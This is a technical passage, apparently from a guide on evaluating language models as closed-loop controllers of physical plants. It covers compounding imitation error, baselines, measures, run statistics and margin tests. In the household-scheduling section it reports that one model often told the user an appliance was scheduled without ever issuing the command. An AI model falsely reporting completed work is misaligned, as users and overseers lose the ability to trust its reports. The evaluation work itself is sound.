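For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes on the expert's states is εT = 1, but the bound εT² is 100, so every step of the run could be bad. In the worst plant one can build by hand, the first mistake makes every later step bad, and a 100-step run has about 37 bad steps on average. A ten-step run on the same plant has about 0.5, so making the run ten times as long produces about 70 times as many bad steps.

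*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a condition under which the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. The extra cost is at most uεT, where ε is the error rate on the states that the controller itself visits and u is the most that one wrong command can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With the same numbers, this bound is 1 if a mistake spoils only its own step and 5 if it spoils five steps. If even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again εT².

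Their training method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), is meant to achieve a low error rate on these states. It first trains a controller on the expert's log. That controller then runs the plant, and the expert supplies the right command for every state that occurs. The method adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new controller on the whole collection and repeats the process.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a simple controller steered a kart from a small camera image. Training on more laps by the human driver did not help, because the laps were very similar and showed few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the controller trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before an obstacle and its log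 did not show what to do right beside one.

Many logs contain a few far states. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) covers this case with a ratio C. If no state is more than C times as common in the controller's runs as in the expert's, the extra cost is at most uCεT, with ε again measured on the expert's states. In the state-mix example, far states are eight times as common in the loop as in the log, so the average error is at most 8 × 2.95% = 23.6%. The actual figure is 16.6%. If the log contains no far states, C is infinite and only the quadratic bound applies. A tester cannot calculate C from the log alone, because C depends on which states the plant reaches under the model's control.

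### When the growth is slower, and when it is faster

The quadratic bound is a worst case for a given error rate per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead bounds the loss by P times the total reward at stake, where P is the probability that the controller and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. The paper proves that P is roughly inversely proportional to the number of expert runs used for training, regardless of run length. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the total loss then grows with T, not T².

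Both results can be true because they hold different things fixed. If P stays the same as runs get longer, the error per step, ε, must fall as 1/T, so εT² also grows only in proportion to T. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the share of the total reward that was lost did not increase with run length.

The proof applies when the expert always gives the same command in the same state, one controller handles all steps, the type of network used can represent the expert exactly, and training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual objective for language models. A language model fine-tuned on expert runs may come close to these conditions. A general model that only receives a prompt has had no such training, so there is no guarantee that its error per step is lower in longer runs.

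Continuous commands are a harder case. A controller can come very close to the expert's heater setting at every step without matching it exactly, and P is then 1. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error in operation can then grow exponentially. Their result covers controllers whose command varies smoothly with the present reading, with at most a random error of the same kind in every state. For any training method that produces such controllers, the error in operation on one of the plants they construct is at least on the order of 1.05^T times the offline error, up to a ceiling. For T = 100 this factor is about 130. A language model's commands are discrete because it writes them with a limited number of digits, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can compound in the same way.

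These plants are stable even without control. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of them with the input held at zero. The errors were larger at first than those of the learned controllers, but they did not accumulate, and zero input eventually outperformed every learned controller tested.

A stable plant alone therefore does not prevent this growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the growth cannot occur if the plant and the learned controller together form a stable loop and the controller's commands vary smoothly with the reading. The total error in operation is then at most a constant times the total offline error, as in the bound for the tank. The log alone may not show whether the loop is stable.

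*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows how a stable plant can help a controller that produces a sequence of commands and carries it out without checking new readings. If the plant is stable by itself and the sequence is long enough, earlier deviations fade before the controller can react to them and make them worse. The tank in the running example is not stable in this way, because its deviation stays the same when u = 0. A plant with a fast inner controller often is, since the inner controller returns the plant to whatever target it receives.

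For plants that are unstable without control, Zhang and colleagues instead add random noise to the expert's commands while recording the log, so that the log includes small deviations and the expert's corrections. They prove that this can keep errors from growing exponentially without asking the expert to label the learner's states. The guarantee holds only if the expert can recover from the noise, and adding noise to a real reactor's commands would need its own safety limits.

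### An accurate flow estimator that failed in the loop

*Offline accuracy is not enough* (Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli, 2026) traced this kind of failure in a simulated turbulent flow, using a system with a small neural network, not a language model. Turbulence near a wall increases friction. Opposition control reduces that friction by blowing and sucking fluid through the wall in the opposite direction to the motion of the fluid slightly above it. When the motion above the wall was known exactly, this method reduced drag by 22.7%.

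Practical sensors sit on the wall and cannot measure that motion directly, so the researchers trained the network to estimate it from the friction forces at the wall. On held-out data from the exactly controlled flow, the estimates had a correlation of 0.987 with the true motion. When the estimates were used to control the wall, the correlation fell below 0.5 within about five control cycles and reached zero within 15 to 20. The simulation broke down shortly afterwards.

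The imperfect commands had changed the flow. Within one cycle, the coherence between the wall forces and the motion above, a measure of how closely they are related, fell from about 0.85 to 0.45. The network also put slightly too much fine detail into its estimates. This made no measurable difference offline, but in the loop the wall fed the excess detail into the flow, where its energy grew about a hundredfold within ten cycles and corrupted the next sensor readings.

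Smoothing the commands over time only delayed the breakdown. In a comparison that used simpler linear estimators, averaging each estimate with earlier ones doubled the time to failure from about 33 to 66 cycles, but the estimates were less accurate throughout. Smoothing would have looked like an improvement if only the time to failure had been measured.

Cavallazzi and colleagues then filtered out detail finer than the training flow contained and rescaled the remaining detail to match its strength in that flow. The table shows the effect over 200 cycles.

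| Treatment of the estimates | Correlation with the true motion | Drag reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | −4.3% |
| Filtering only | 0.58 | 16.8% |
| Rescaling only | 0.49 | 17.9% |
| Both | 0.85 | 21.6% |

With both treatments, the loop no longer broke down, but drag reduction averaged only 14.6% over 1,000 cycles. The flow had settled into a state with stronger fluctuations than those in the network's training data. The researchers recorded the wall forces and the true motion in this run, retrained the network on them, and then repeated the procedure with data from the retrained controller.

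After one retraining, the drag reduction averaged 21.0% but declined during the run. After a second retraining, it held steady at 19.7%. Someone comparing only the averages would choose the version that was getting worse. The run lasted only about five turnovers of the large eddies, so a slower decline could have gone unnoticed.

Retraining required filtering, because without filtering the run ended too soon to supply useful data. Filtering alone left the controller performing much worse than the exact method. The simulation supplied the correct label, the motion above the wall, for every new state without extra work. Cavallazzi and colleagues consider the procedure attractive for experiments, but a real experiment would lack this label.

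### Three sources of degradation

*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) distinguishes three ways a trained network can do worse in a control loop.

- **Identification error** is already present before deployment. A controller usually has to keep the plant stable while the log is being recorded. Its commands respond to disturbances, and the network can mistake this connection for the behaviour of the plant. The glucose forecasters that got the effect of insulin the wrong way round had a fault of this kind.
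- **Action error** appears at deployment, when the network's commands move the plant to states that differ from those in the log.
- **Tracking error** affects a network that continues to learn in operation. The best settings for the network change as the states change, and the network lags behind them.

A language model can acquire an identification error if developers fine-tune it on such a log or copy parts of the log into its prompt as examples. Action error can occur in any language model that controls a plant. Tracking error can occur only if the model's weights or the examples in its prompt are updated during operation.

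Lippi tested the network on a simulated joint that becomes stiffer at larger angles. A conventional controller ran throughout, and the network added a correction to the controller's commands. The network learned from 150 samples of a movement of up to 0.3 radians, where the extra stiffness hardly matters. Lippi then switched to a much larger movement without retraining the network, and 64 of 100 runs diverged.

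In the 36 runs that stayed stable, the frozen network had a mean squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the conventional controller alone, so it looks like an improvement if one ignores the failed runs. A version that carefully adjusted its weights during operation reached an error of 0.004, but when it adjusted them too aggressively, the error rose to 19.3.

The experiment shows that a network with an offline error of only 0.0001 can fail badly, but it does not isolate the effect of the network's action error. Any controller that followed the larger movement would have brought the joint into unfamiliar states. The flow study is better evidence that a controller's own actions can lead it into such states, because the task stayed the same and only the source of the commands changed.

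### Earlier answers that stay in the prompt

A controller's command normally affects its next answer by changing the state of the plant. If the prompt also contains earlier commands, they can influence the answer directly. Spencer and colleagues describe a similar problem in self-driving cars. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a network that imitates drivers can learn to repeat its previous action and keep braking after one mistaken decision to brake.

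The tank shows why an offline test can misjudge such copying. Suppose the model's command is 80% its previous command and 20% the expert's answer to the present reading:

u = 0.8 × u(previous) + 0.2 × (−0.5x).

In the expert's run, the deviation halves at every step, so the previous command is always −x, where x is the present deviation. On these prompts, the model's answer is −0.8x − 0.1x = −0.9x. This looks like a gain of 0.9, which would remove 90% of the deviation in one step.

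In the loop, the model gets its own previous command instead. From x = 1 with no earlier correction, its first command is only −0.1. The commands then build up and continue after the temperature reaches the setpoint. The deviation reaches −0.33 after 90 seconds, whereas the expert never overshoots. A paired probe that changes only the latest reading would measure a gain of 0.1, which also does little to reveal the overshoot. To detect the copying, a tester has to vary the previous command while holding the reading fixed.

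Language models can also become less accurate after seeing their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a simple task that has no physical plant. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but when the best one, Qwen3 32B, had to answer without reasoning, it made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

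Longer prompts could explain part of this decline. To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length has an effect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. The decline isn't just an old mistake carried forward, because an answer counts as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

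Earlier errors affected larger models at least as much as smaller ones. Models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, but reasoning also delays the response, so a tester cannot assume that it will improve control. The experiment tested 2025 models on arithmetic, and the size of the effect does not carry over to controlling a heater, but the results show that performance depends on the content of the history as well as its length.

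The model may also have to keep a running total, such as the accumulated deviation for a controller's integral term. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models that wrote down a counter and read it back at every step. Extra blocks of text in the prompt damaged the counter far more than they damaged the work within each step. A model could therefore respond sensibly to each temperature while its record of the accumulated deviation became wrong.

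Some prompts also retain the model's earlier reasoning. If the model wrongly attributes a high reading to a faulty sensor, that explanation stays in the prompt and may lead the model to repeat the mistake at the next step. The numerical experiments above do not measure this effect. A tester can check for it by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the earlier explanations in the prompt.

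### Scoring the model on its own states

To find out whether the states a model produces by its own actions explain a poor run, a tester can build a new offline test with prompts from the model's runs and score it the same way as before.

The software first saves every complete prompt, including any history, and the model's answer from several closed-loop runs in a simulator. It also has to save the simulator's full state, because the prompt may leave out something that matters, such as the temperature of the heating element. Failed runs must stay in the collection, since they contain the states that led to the failure. A run that got stuck can produce hundreds of nearly identical prompts, so the tester can label a sample of them and weight the results by how often the state occurred.

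Next, each prompt needs a reference answer. A trusted rule can supply it if the rule works far from the setpoint as well as near it. A rule tuned only for small deviations is unreliable for large ones, so the tester may need a human operator or an optimisation in the simulator instead. The reference answer must also respect the actuator's limits. If the tank's command must lie between −1 and 1, the reference answer at x = 4 is −1, not −2.

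The tester then resends the saved prompts to the model and scores the answers. The original log has to go through the same procedure, with the same model version, reference rule and tolerance. Reporting near and far states separately helps, as in this invented example.

| Prompts | Share of far states | Error near the setpoint | Error far from it | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 5% | 1% | 40% | 2.95% |
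| Model's own runs | 40% | 3% | 50% | 21.8% |

Applying the log's two error rates to the new mix of states gives an overall error rate of 16.6%, so the change in the mix accounts for 13.7 percentage points of the increase. The other 5.2 points come from higher error rates within the two groups. The "far" category may be too broad, with the model's far states lying further out than the expert's. The history in the prompt may also be a cause.

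To test whether the history in the prompt affects the model's answers, the tester can have a trusted controller bring the simulator to the same state, then compare the model's answers to the prompts from the two runs. Replacing the old commands in a saved prompt is less reliable because the temperatures that follow would no longer match the commands. If the prompt has no history, the tester can skip this step.

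The original log often contains too few states far from the setpoint for a useful comparison. Among 1,000 prompts, about 50 would describe such states, and an error rate of 40% on those 50 would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. With 200 such prompts, the standard error falls to 3.5 points. The real uncertainty is larger because prompts from the same run resemble each other. It is therefore better to take a few prompts from each of many runs.

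Distance from a reference answer has the same weakness here as on the original log, because several commands may be good. If the simulator can restart from a saved state, the tester can measure the command's effect instead. In one run, the model issues a single command and the trusted controller then takes over. In a second run from the same state, the trusted controller issues every command. The difference in control performance between the two runs shows how much the model's command helped or hurt.

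For the tank, we can judge a command by the sum of the absolute deviations that follow it, where a lower total is better. From x = 1, the expert's later deviations are 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 1. If the model answers −0.4 and the expert then takes over, the total is 0.6 + 0.3 + … = 1.2, which is 0.2 more than the expert's. If the model answers −1, the later deviations are all zero, so the total is 1 less than the expert's. An exact-match score would count both answers as errors.

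If each simulation continues to the end of the original run, the tester can add up these differences over every step of the model's runs, and the average total will equal the model's whole disadvantage against the trusted controller. This follows from the proof that Ross and colleagues give for their linear bound. The tester can then see which states contribute most to the disadvantage.

A model with low error on both sets of prompts may still control the plant poorly, because its answers may arrive too late or many small errors within the tolerance may add up to a bias. If the error is high on both sets but the model controls well, the reference is probably too narrow.

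The new prompts are specific to the controller that produced them. If the model, its wording or its response latency changes, the plant may reach different states, as it did after the first retraining in the flow study. The saved prompts are then another fixed log, so the tester has to record new runs.

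## Building and reading a closed-loop test

A closed-loop test takes eight steps:

1. Choose a simulator of the plant.
2. Decide how its clock runs while the model computes.
3. Freeze the model version, prompt template, parser and fallback as one assembly.
4. Choose starting states, setpoint changes, disturbances, sensor noise and faults.
5. Choose baseline controllers for comparison.
6. Choose the measures and define what counts as a failure.
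7. Run the model and the baselines under the same conditions.
8. Score the runs.

The tester should settle the first six before looking at any results, because almost any controller can look good on some measures and starting states if there are enough to choose from.

### A small rig with a known answer

It helps to try the whole procedure first on a task where the correct command is known at every step. Researchers have built such a test from a simulated oven and a language model running on a desktop computer. The prompt contains an on-off rule in plain English, with a target of 150 °C and a tolerance of 10 °C. The model has to switch the heater on when the oven is too cold, off when it is too hot, and otherwise repeat its last command. It may answer only 0 or 1. After several invalid answers, the software applies the same rule in ordinary code.

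In the reported run, the model gave the same command as the coded rule at every step, and each controller switched the heater 20 times. Sensor noise raised the model's count only to 21. Without the instruction to repeat the last command in between, the count rose to 58.

Even with perfect agreement, the oven was within its temperature band only 70% of the time. The run includes the initial heating, and the rule acts only once the temperature has reached an edge of the band. The version that switched 58 times was within the band 92% of the time but caused more wear on the heater. A test therefore needs separate measures of how correctly the rule is followed and how well the plant is controlled.

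This rig mainly checks the software. It reveals little about a model's ability to choose a gain, because the prompt already contains the whole control law. The tester should apply the coded rule to the reading and previous command in the model's own prompt. If the model and the rule disagree, the tester can then examine that prompt for a badly worded threshold, a parser fault or an outdated reading. Comparing two separate runs minute by minute would be misleading, because the two ovens have different temperatures after the first disagreement.

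### The simulator and its clock

A simulator of a real plant has to reproduce whatever affects the gain and the delay: the actuator's strength, limits and warm-up time, and the sensor's lag. The tester can check this by comparing the simulator's response to a sudden change in heater setting with a recording from the plant. The simulator also has to save and restore its complete state, and report the true temperature separately from the sensor reading.

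A single program should control the simulator's clock. In *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, one component collects the readings, calls the model, checks the answer and advances the physics, and the clock is paused while the model answers. The component logs both the requested and the applied command, so a tester can see when a safety check has clipped or rejected an answer.

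A test can use a live clock even if the simulator runs more slowly than the plant. *Roboclock* (2026) does this with a method called block-and-replay. The software saves the plant's state at the moment of the reading, stops the physics and times the model's answer. It then restores the state and advances the plant by the measured latency, plus a fixed delay for the control interface, while the earlier commands stay in force. The new command takes effect after that, with the same action age it would have on the real plant.

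*VLALagBench* (2026) also converts the latency of robot controllers into simulator steps, but it extends each task's deadline by the steps spent waiting, to measure the quality of the movements separately from the delay. A plant test should instead end at a fixed plant time, because a tank keeps losing heat while the model computes its next action.

The latencies must come from the equipment that will run the controller. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures latency from the newest camera frame until the plan reaches the controller, including processing and transport. A tester can record a few hundred of these latencies and replay them in their original order, which preserves any runs of slow answers from the server.

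Server load also makes a live-clock test hard to repeat. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a token clock, which advances the environment by one second for every 64 tokens the model generates. The success rates below are for 50 tasks with changing web pages and games, run with high reasoning effort.

| Clock | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 70% | 70% |
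| Token | 30% | 34% |
| Live | 14% | 24% |

The token clock adds time for longer answers in a way that other laboratories can reproduce, but it leaves out delays from the network and the provider's queue. Deciding whether to use the controller therefore requires a test with the live clock. A second run with the paused clock shows how much of the trouble comes from delay. Invalid answers must also take up time. When a model produces no valid action, Tang and colleagues substitute "wait" and let the clock run for as long as the failed answer took.

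### Freezing the assembly

The assembly includes the parser, the fallback and the timing as well as the model and its prompt. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that changing only the control rate or the amount of history in the input produces a different system.

Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one such part. They had language models schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger for the cheapest hours of the day. With tool calls in a fixed structure, GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, found the cheapest schedule in all 36 runs. When the software had to extract the same calls from free text, GPT-4o-mini found the cheapest schedule in 31% of runs. With free text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed half of its runs. In most of its failures with a single appliance, it told the user that the appliance was scheduled but never issued the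 command.

Rewording the prompt can fix one fault and cause another. Adding an instruction that hard limits take priority over cost raised Qwen-3 32B's success rate on conflicting deadlines from 75% to 92%. Its success rate after a failure of the price tool fell from 100% to 33%, though this drop is based on very few runs. After any change to the assembly, the tester has to repeat the whole set of conditions, including those the change was not meant to affect.

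The test software needs the same care. *TRACE* (2026), a study of simulated robots that follow a moving target, reports that after changes to the code, an evaluation in September agreed with the one from April on only 74.6% of episodes. Its corrected evaluator clears the robot's history, stored images, controller state and last action between episodes. The equivalent for a language-model controller is to clear the conversation, any stored running total and the last accepted setpoint, so that nothing carries over from one run to the next.

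### Conditions and baselines

For the tank, the software could draw each run's starting temperature at random between 55 and 65 °C, change the setpoint once by up to 5 °C, add a draught of random strength and duration, and give the thermometer a random error of about 0.1 °C. The ranges should match the conditions expected in operation, because a failure rate applies only to the conditions tested.

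Rare faults belong in a separate list of fixed cases, such as a thermometer stuck at one value, a missing reading, a heater at half power, or a model provider that is unreachable for two minutes. The tester reports each case separately, because if these cases were averaged with the ordinary runs, the failure rate would depend mostly on how many of them the tester had included.

Such cases can separate controllers that look equal in normal operation. GPT-4o-mini, which had been perfect on ordinary days, broke the household's power limit in every run where Jonah and colleagues made the limit matter. Its schedules in those runs also cost less than the best legal one, so a score based on cost alone would have ranked them higher.

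A change of environment can reverse a ranking of controllers. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) used four cooperating language-model agents to irrigate and fertilise a simulated wheat field. Its main baseline was a controller trained by trial and error in the same simulator.

| Conditions | Language-model agents | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, place and soil used for training | 4,152 kg/ha | 5,976 kg/ha |
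| Different weather, place and soil | 6,519 kg/ha | 110 kg/ha |

The trained controller's performance collapsed in the second environment. This is good evidence that the agents cope better with the change, but a retrained controller would have been a stronger baseline. Kaushik and colleagues also included two simpler baselines, one that never intervened and one that followed a fixed schedule.

A test on a physical plant needs at least three baselines. The first leaves the actuator at its steady setting for the whole run. The second holds whatever command was in force when the run began. The third is a PID controller with the same sensor, control interval and actuator limits as the model. If the model cannot beat both of the first two, it is not useful as a controller for that plant. In earlier simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, for example, an input of zero eventually outperformed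 every learned controller.

Comparing a language model with an untuned PID controller makes the model look better than it is. The tester should tune the PID controller on separate runs, using the cycle that *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) takes from engineering practice: observe the response, diagnose it, adjust the gains and validate the result. It also helps to run the PID controller twice, once at its natural speed and once with the model's delay added and the gains retuned. The first run shows how well a conventional controller can hold the plant. The second shows how much of the model's disadvantage any controller with the same delay would share.

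Baselines also give a score its scale. Jonah and colleagues use

share of possible savings = 100 × (J_timer − J_model) / (J_timer − J_best),

where J is the cost over a week, "timer" is a simple night-time timer and "best" is the cheapest schedule possible with perfect knowledge. The timer cost £51.27, the best schedule £24.10 and GPT-4o-mini's schedules £24.63, so the model captured 98.0% of the possible savings. A conventional optimiser that looked only at prices captured 98.1%. Without that last figure, the model's result would seem to be an argument for using a language model to find cheap hours. With it, the case has to rest on something else, such as the ability to take requests in plain English.

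### What each measure misses

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time-weighted error | Average size of the deviation, with each value weighted by how long it lasted | A short but dangerous peak |
| Overshoot | Furthest distance past the setpoint, as a share of the change required | Sluggishness: a controller that never reaches the setpoint scores zero |
| Settling time | Time until the deviation enters a chosen band and stays there | The size of the swings before that |
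| Time outside limits | Total time beyond the permitted range | How far outside the plant went |
| Actuator movement | Sum of the sizes of all changes in the command, or the number of switches | Whether the movement was useful: a frozen actuator scores best |
| Fallback rate | Share of cycles in which the fallback supplied the command | Valid answers that were wrong |
| Worst run | The poorest result of any single run | How rare it is, and it gets worse as the number of runs grows |

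All temperature measures should use the simulator's true temperature at every simulator step. A tester who uses only the readings in the prompts scores a slow model on fewer moments and misses any peak between two readings. A run that never settles has no settling time, so averaging only the runs that settle would make the model look better than it is.

The table below shows four of the measures for the tank. Each run starts one degree above the setpoint and lasts ten minutes, and the settling band is 0.1 degrees on either side of the setpoint. The numbers come from the ten-second readings of the ideal tank.

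| Controller | Time-weighted error | Overshoot | Settling time | Heater movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rule, no delay | 0.03 | 0 | 40 s | 1.0 |
| Gain of 0.1, no delay | 0.17 | 0 | 220 s | 0.2 |
| Expert's rule, 20 s delay | 0.21 | 75% | 400 s | 3.6 |

The last two controllers have almost equally poor time-weighted error, but their overshoot and heater movement show that one responds too weakly and the other overcorrects.

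Often no controller is best on every measure. In *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model sets the heating and cooling targets for five zones of a simulated office every 15 minutes. The measures are energy use and the share of occupied time outside the comfort range. In all three June tests, a fixed seasonal schedule kept the office comfortable slightly more often than ThermoLLM, but it used more energy than any other controller. ThermoLLM came first in a combined score that gave both measures equal weight. A building owner who cared only about comfort would have chosen the schedule, so a combined score is useful only alongside the separate measures.

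The other results can be credited to the model only if the fallback rate is low. ThermoLLM's was 0.07%, or about one cycle every two weeks. If the fallback had supplied a third of the commands, the energy figure would reflect a mixture of two controllers. Reports should give the rate during disturbances separately, because an average over quiet weeks can hide the fact that a model gives invalid answers whenever something unusual happens.

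The worst run matters because averages and medians can hide rare but severe failures. In the household tests, Qwen-3 32B's typical schedule cost no more than the best possible one, but its worst schedule cost 123% more.

### Why the run is the unit of evidence

A week of 15-minute decisions contains 672 steps, but they are not independent observations because each command affects the next reading. In the tank with a gain of 0.5 and random command errors, half of every deviation carries over to the next step, so an average of n readings is only as precise as an average of n/3 independent readings. With a gain of 0.1, the equivalent number of independent readings is n/19. The starting state and any early mistake that stays in the prompt can affect the whole run, and running the test for longer does not average them out.

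The tester should therefore reduce each run to one value per measure and calculate the spread between runs. To get an interval around the average, *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a paper on software agents, resamples whole runs instead of single steps. The method draws complete runs at random, with repeats allowed, averages them, and does this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval. The method needs more than a handful of runs to be reliable.

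Bhatt and colleagues show how much runs can vary under identical conditions. They compared ThermoLLM with DARLIN, an earlier language-model controller that bases its decisions on summaries of research papers. Both used the same model at a sampling temperature of zero, which should make its answers as repeatable as possible. Each controller ran five times on the same simulated June week in Arizona.

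| Measure | ThermoLLM | DARLIN |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (kWh) | 304.80 ± 0.27 | 335.04 ± 35.61 |
| Comfort violations | 9.11 ± 0.36% | 11.76 ± 2.10% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs. DARLIN's energy use varied more than a hundred times as much as ThermoLLM's, and even five runs are enough to establish a difference that large. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the difference to the summaries, which the model writes anew at each control step.

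The difference in average energy use is less certain. DARLIN's average has a standard error of about 16 kWh, so the 95% interval for ThermoLLM's advantage is about −14 to 74 kWh. The difference in comfort violations is just significant at the 5% level. A single run of each controller could have shown a large advantage, a small one or none.

A mean and a standard deviation also don't show how the individual results were distributed. Four weeks at 319 kWh and one at 399 kWh would give almost exactly DARLIN's figures, as would five weeks spread evenly over a wide range. The first pattern would call for investigating one bad run, and the second for changing the design. With so few runs, publishing all the values is best.

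Since the weather was the same every time, the spread in this table comes only from the controllers and does not indicate how either would do in another June. Jonah and colleagues likewise repeat every scenario three times and treat the repeats as repeated measurements, not as additional days. The results of Tang and colleagues show why that is necessary. With a live clock, no model succeeded in more than 44% of its attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model would pass at most about 9% of the tasks on all three attempts. The best model passed 36% on all three, because most of the variation was between tasks.

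### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller completes n independent runs without a failure, and its true failure rate is p. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this probability is still 5% is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems by the consequences of their failures, reports that 29 clean runs put the failure rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%. With 2,000 clean runs the bound is 0.15%. If each run represents one hour of operation, a rate of 0.15% would still mean about 13 failures in a year of continuous operation.

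The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and its bound applies only to the conditions tested. If the 2,000 runs consist of 100 starting states with 20 repeats each, and the starting state decides the outcome, they count as only 100 runs and the bound is 3%. If no run included a stuck thermometer, the bound doesn't cover that fault. A single failure in 2,000 independent runs raises the bound to 0.24%. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the exact calculation for any number of failures, based on the binomial distribution.

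According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a controller with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 independent trials of each, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testers can reduce this number by pairing the runs, giving both controllers the same starting state, draughts and sensor noise in each pair. They then analyse the differences within pairs, so an unusually hard run doesn't put either controller at a disadvantage.

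Repeating long runs this many times is expensive. In the wheat simulation of Kaushik and colleagues, one growing season lasts 241 days and takes 964 model calls, four per day, and about 24 million tokens. Thirty seasons would take about 29,000 calls and more than 700 million tokens, and 2,000 seasons would take about 48 billion tokens. The study reports one value for each controller and environment, with no measure of spread. A week of ThermoLLM cost about $13 in model calls, so 2,000 weeks would cost about $26,500.

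A tester with a limited budget can spend most of it on short runs that begin in difficult states, and the rest on a few full-length runs to look for slow drift. Short runs alone would not be enough, because the flow controller whose drag reduction declined during its run looked like the better version until someone examined the trend. *Physical AI* also cites a sequential test for comparing two controllers, which stops once the evidence is sufficient and needs up to 32% fewer trials.

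### Finding the margin

A controller that passes every run may still be close to instability. A margin test gradually makes the loop harder to control until the controller fails.

To test the gain, the software multiplies each command by a factor before it reaches the plant. For a heater, the factor must apply to the difference from the steady setting. If 0.60 holds the tank steady and the model outputs 0.50, a factor of 1.2 gives 0.48. The tester raises the factor in small steps and repeats the runs at each step. For a plant that drifts away by itself, lowering the factor is just as important, because it also needs a minimum gain.

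Under the expert's rule without delay, the tank stays stable until the gain reaches 4 times its normal value of 0.5. A delay of 20 seconds lowers the limit on the gain to 0.618, which is only 1.24 times the normal value. A heater 25% stronger than its rating would exceed that limit.

Runs have to be long near the stability limit. With 20 seconds of delay, the tank's swings halve about every 13 minutes at a factor of 1.2 and double about every 8 minutes at a factor of 1.3. The two cases are hard to tell apart in a ten-minute run, especially with sensor noise. After an hour, the swings have shrunk to about 5% of their initial size in the first case and grown almost 200-fold in the second, unless the heater's limits have capped the growth.

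To test the effect of delay, the software holds back every command for an extra second, then two, and so on. *SWIFT* (2026) did this on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, using a driving controller built on a video model rather than a language model. It ran every route three times at each delay, for 660 runs per delay.

| Added delay | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| None | 372 of 660 |
| 0.1 s | 344 of 660 |
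| 0.5 s | 110 of 660 |
| 1 s | 6 of 660 |

The benchmark normally waits for each decision, so the first row is a paused-clock result. The controller needs about 0.11 seconds per decision, so the second row is the realistic one. The table overstates the effect of delay alone, because each new decision starts only when the last command has taken effect, and a one-second delay therefore also limits the car to one new command per second. The same combination of old readings and long holds brought the tank to its stability limit when requests were sent one at a time. A tester can separate the two effects by keeping the command interval fixed and letting requests overlap.

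Speeding up the plant also gives the model less time to respond. Pan and colleagues ran their games at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed and changed nothing else in the task except the clock information given to the models. In a plant simulator, a higher speed changes the command interval, the disturbances and the plant's own lags all at once, so adding delay gives a clearer result.

A margin applies to one assembly on one plant. The same model has a different margin with a slower heater or a shorter hold. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* makes this point about latency, stating that performance under delay depends on the whole loop, not only on the model. If the prompt lists earlier commands, it should show the multiplied commands instead of the model's own, or the history will not match the temperatures.

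### Tracing a failure to its cause

To find the cause of a failed run, the tester needs a complete log. For every cycle, it should contain the time of the reading, the full prompt, the raw answer and its arrival time, the requested and applied commands, and the true state of the plant. The tester looks for the point where the run first went wrong, since later errors may be consequences.

Three reruns then narrow down the cause. The first pauses the clock and keeps everything else the same. The second keeps the live clock but multiplies the commands by 0.5. The third starts from the plant's state shortly before the failure, with a fresh prompt history. Random disturbances and sensor noise should repeat exactly, or a run may improve by luck.

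Delay and gain can combine to destabilise the loop. At a gain of 0.65 and a delay of 20 seconds, the tank's swings grow, but they die out if the tester either pauses the clock or halves the commands, so neither fault would be enough by itself. The paired prompts that measure the gain offline show whether the gain or the delay is further from its intended value. A longer period also suggests delay, which slows the swings.

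| Cause | Trace in the log | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The reading is recent and ordinary, but the command has the wrong sign or size. A constant offset suggests the same error at every step. | Resending the prompt with the clock paused reproduces the error, at least in some answers. |
| Late answer | Each command suits the reading in its prompt, but the plant has moved by the time it takes effect. The plant swings slowly, with a cycle several times as long as the action age. | The swings die out when the clock is paused. |
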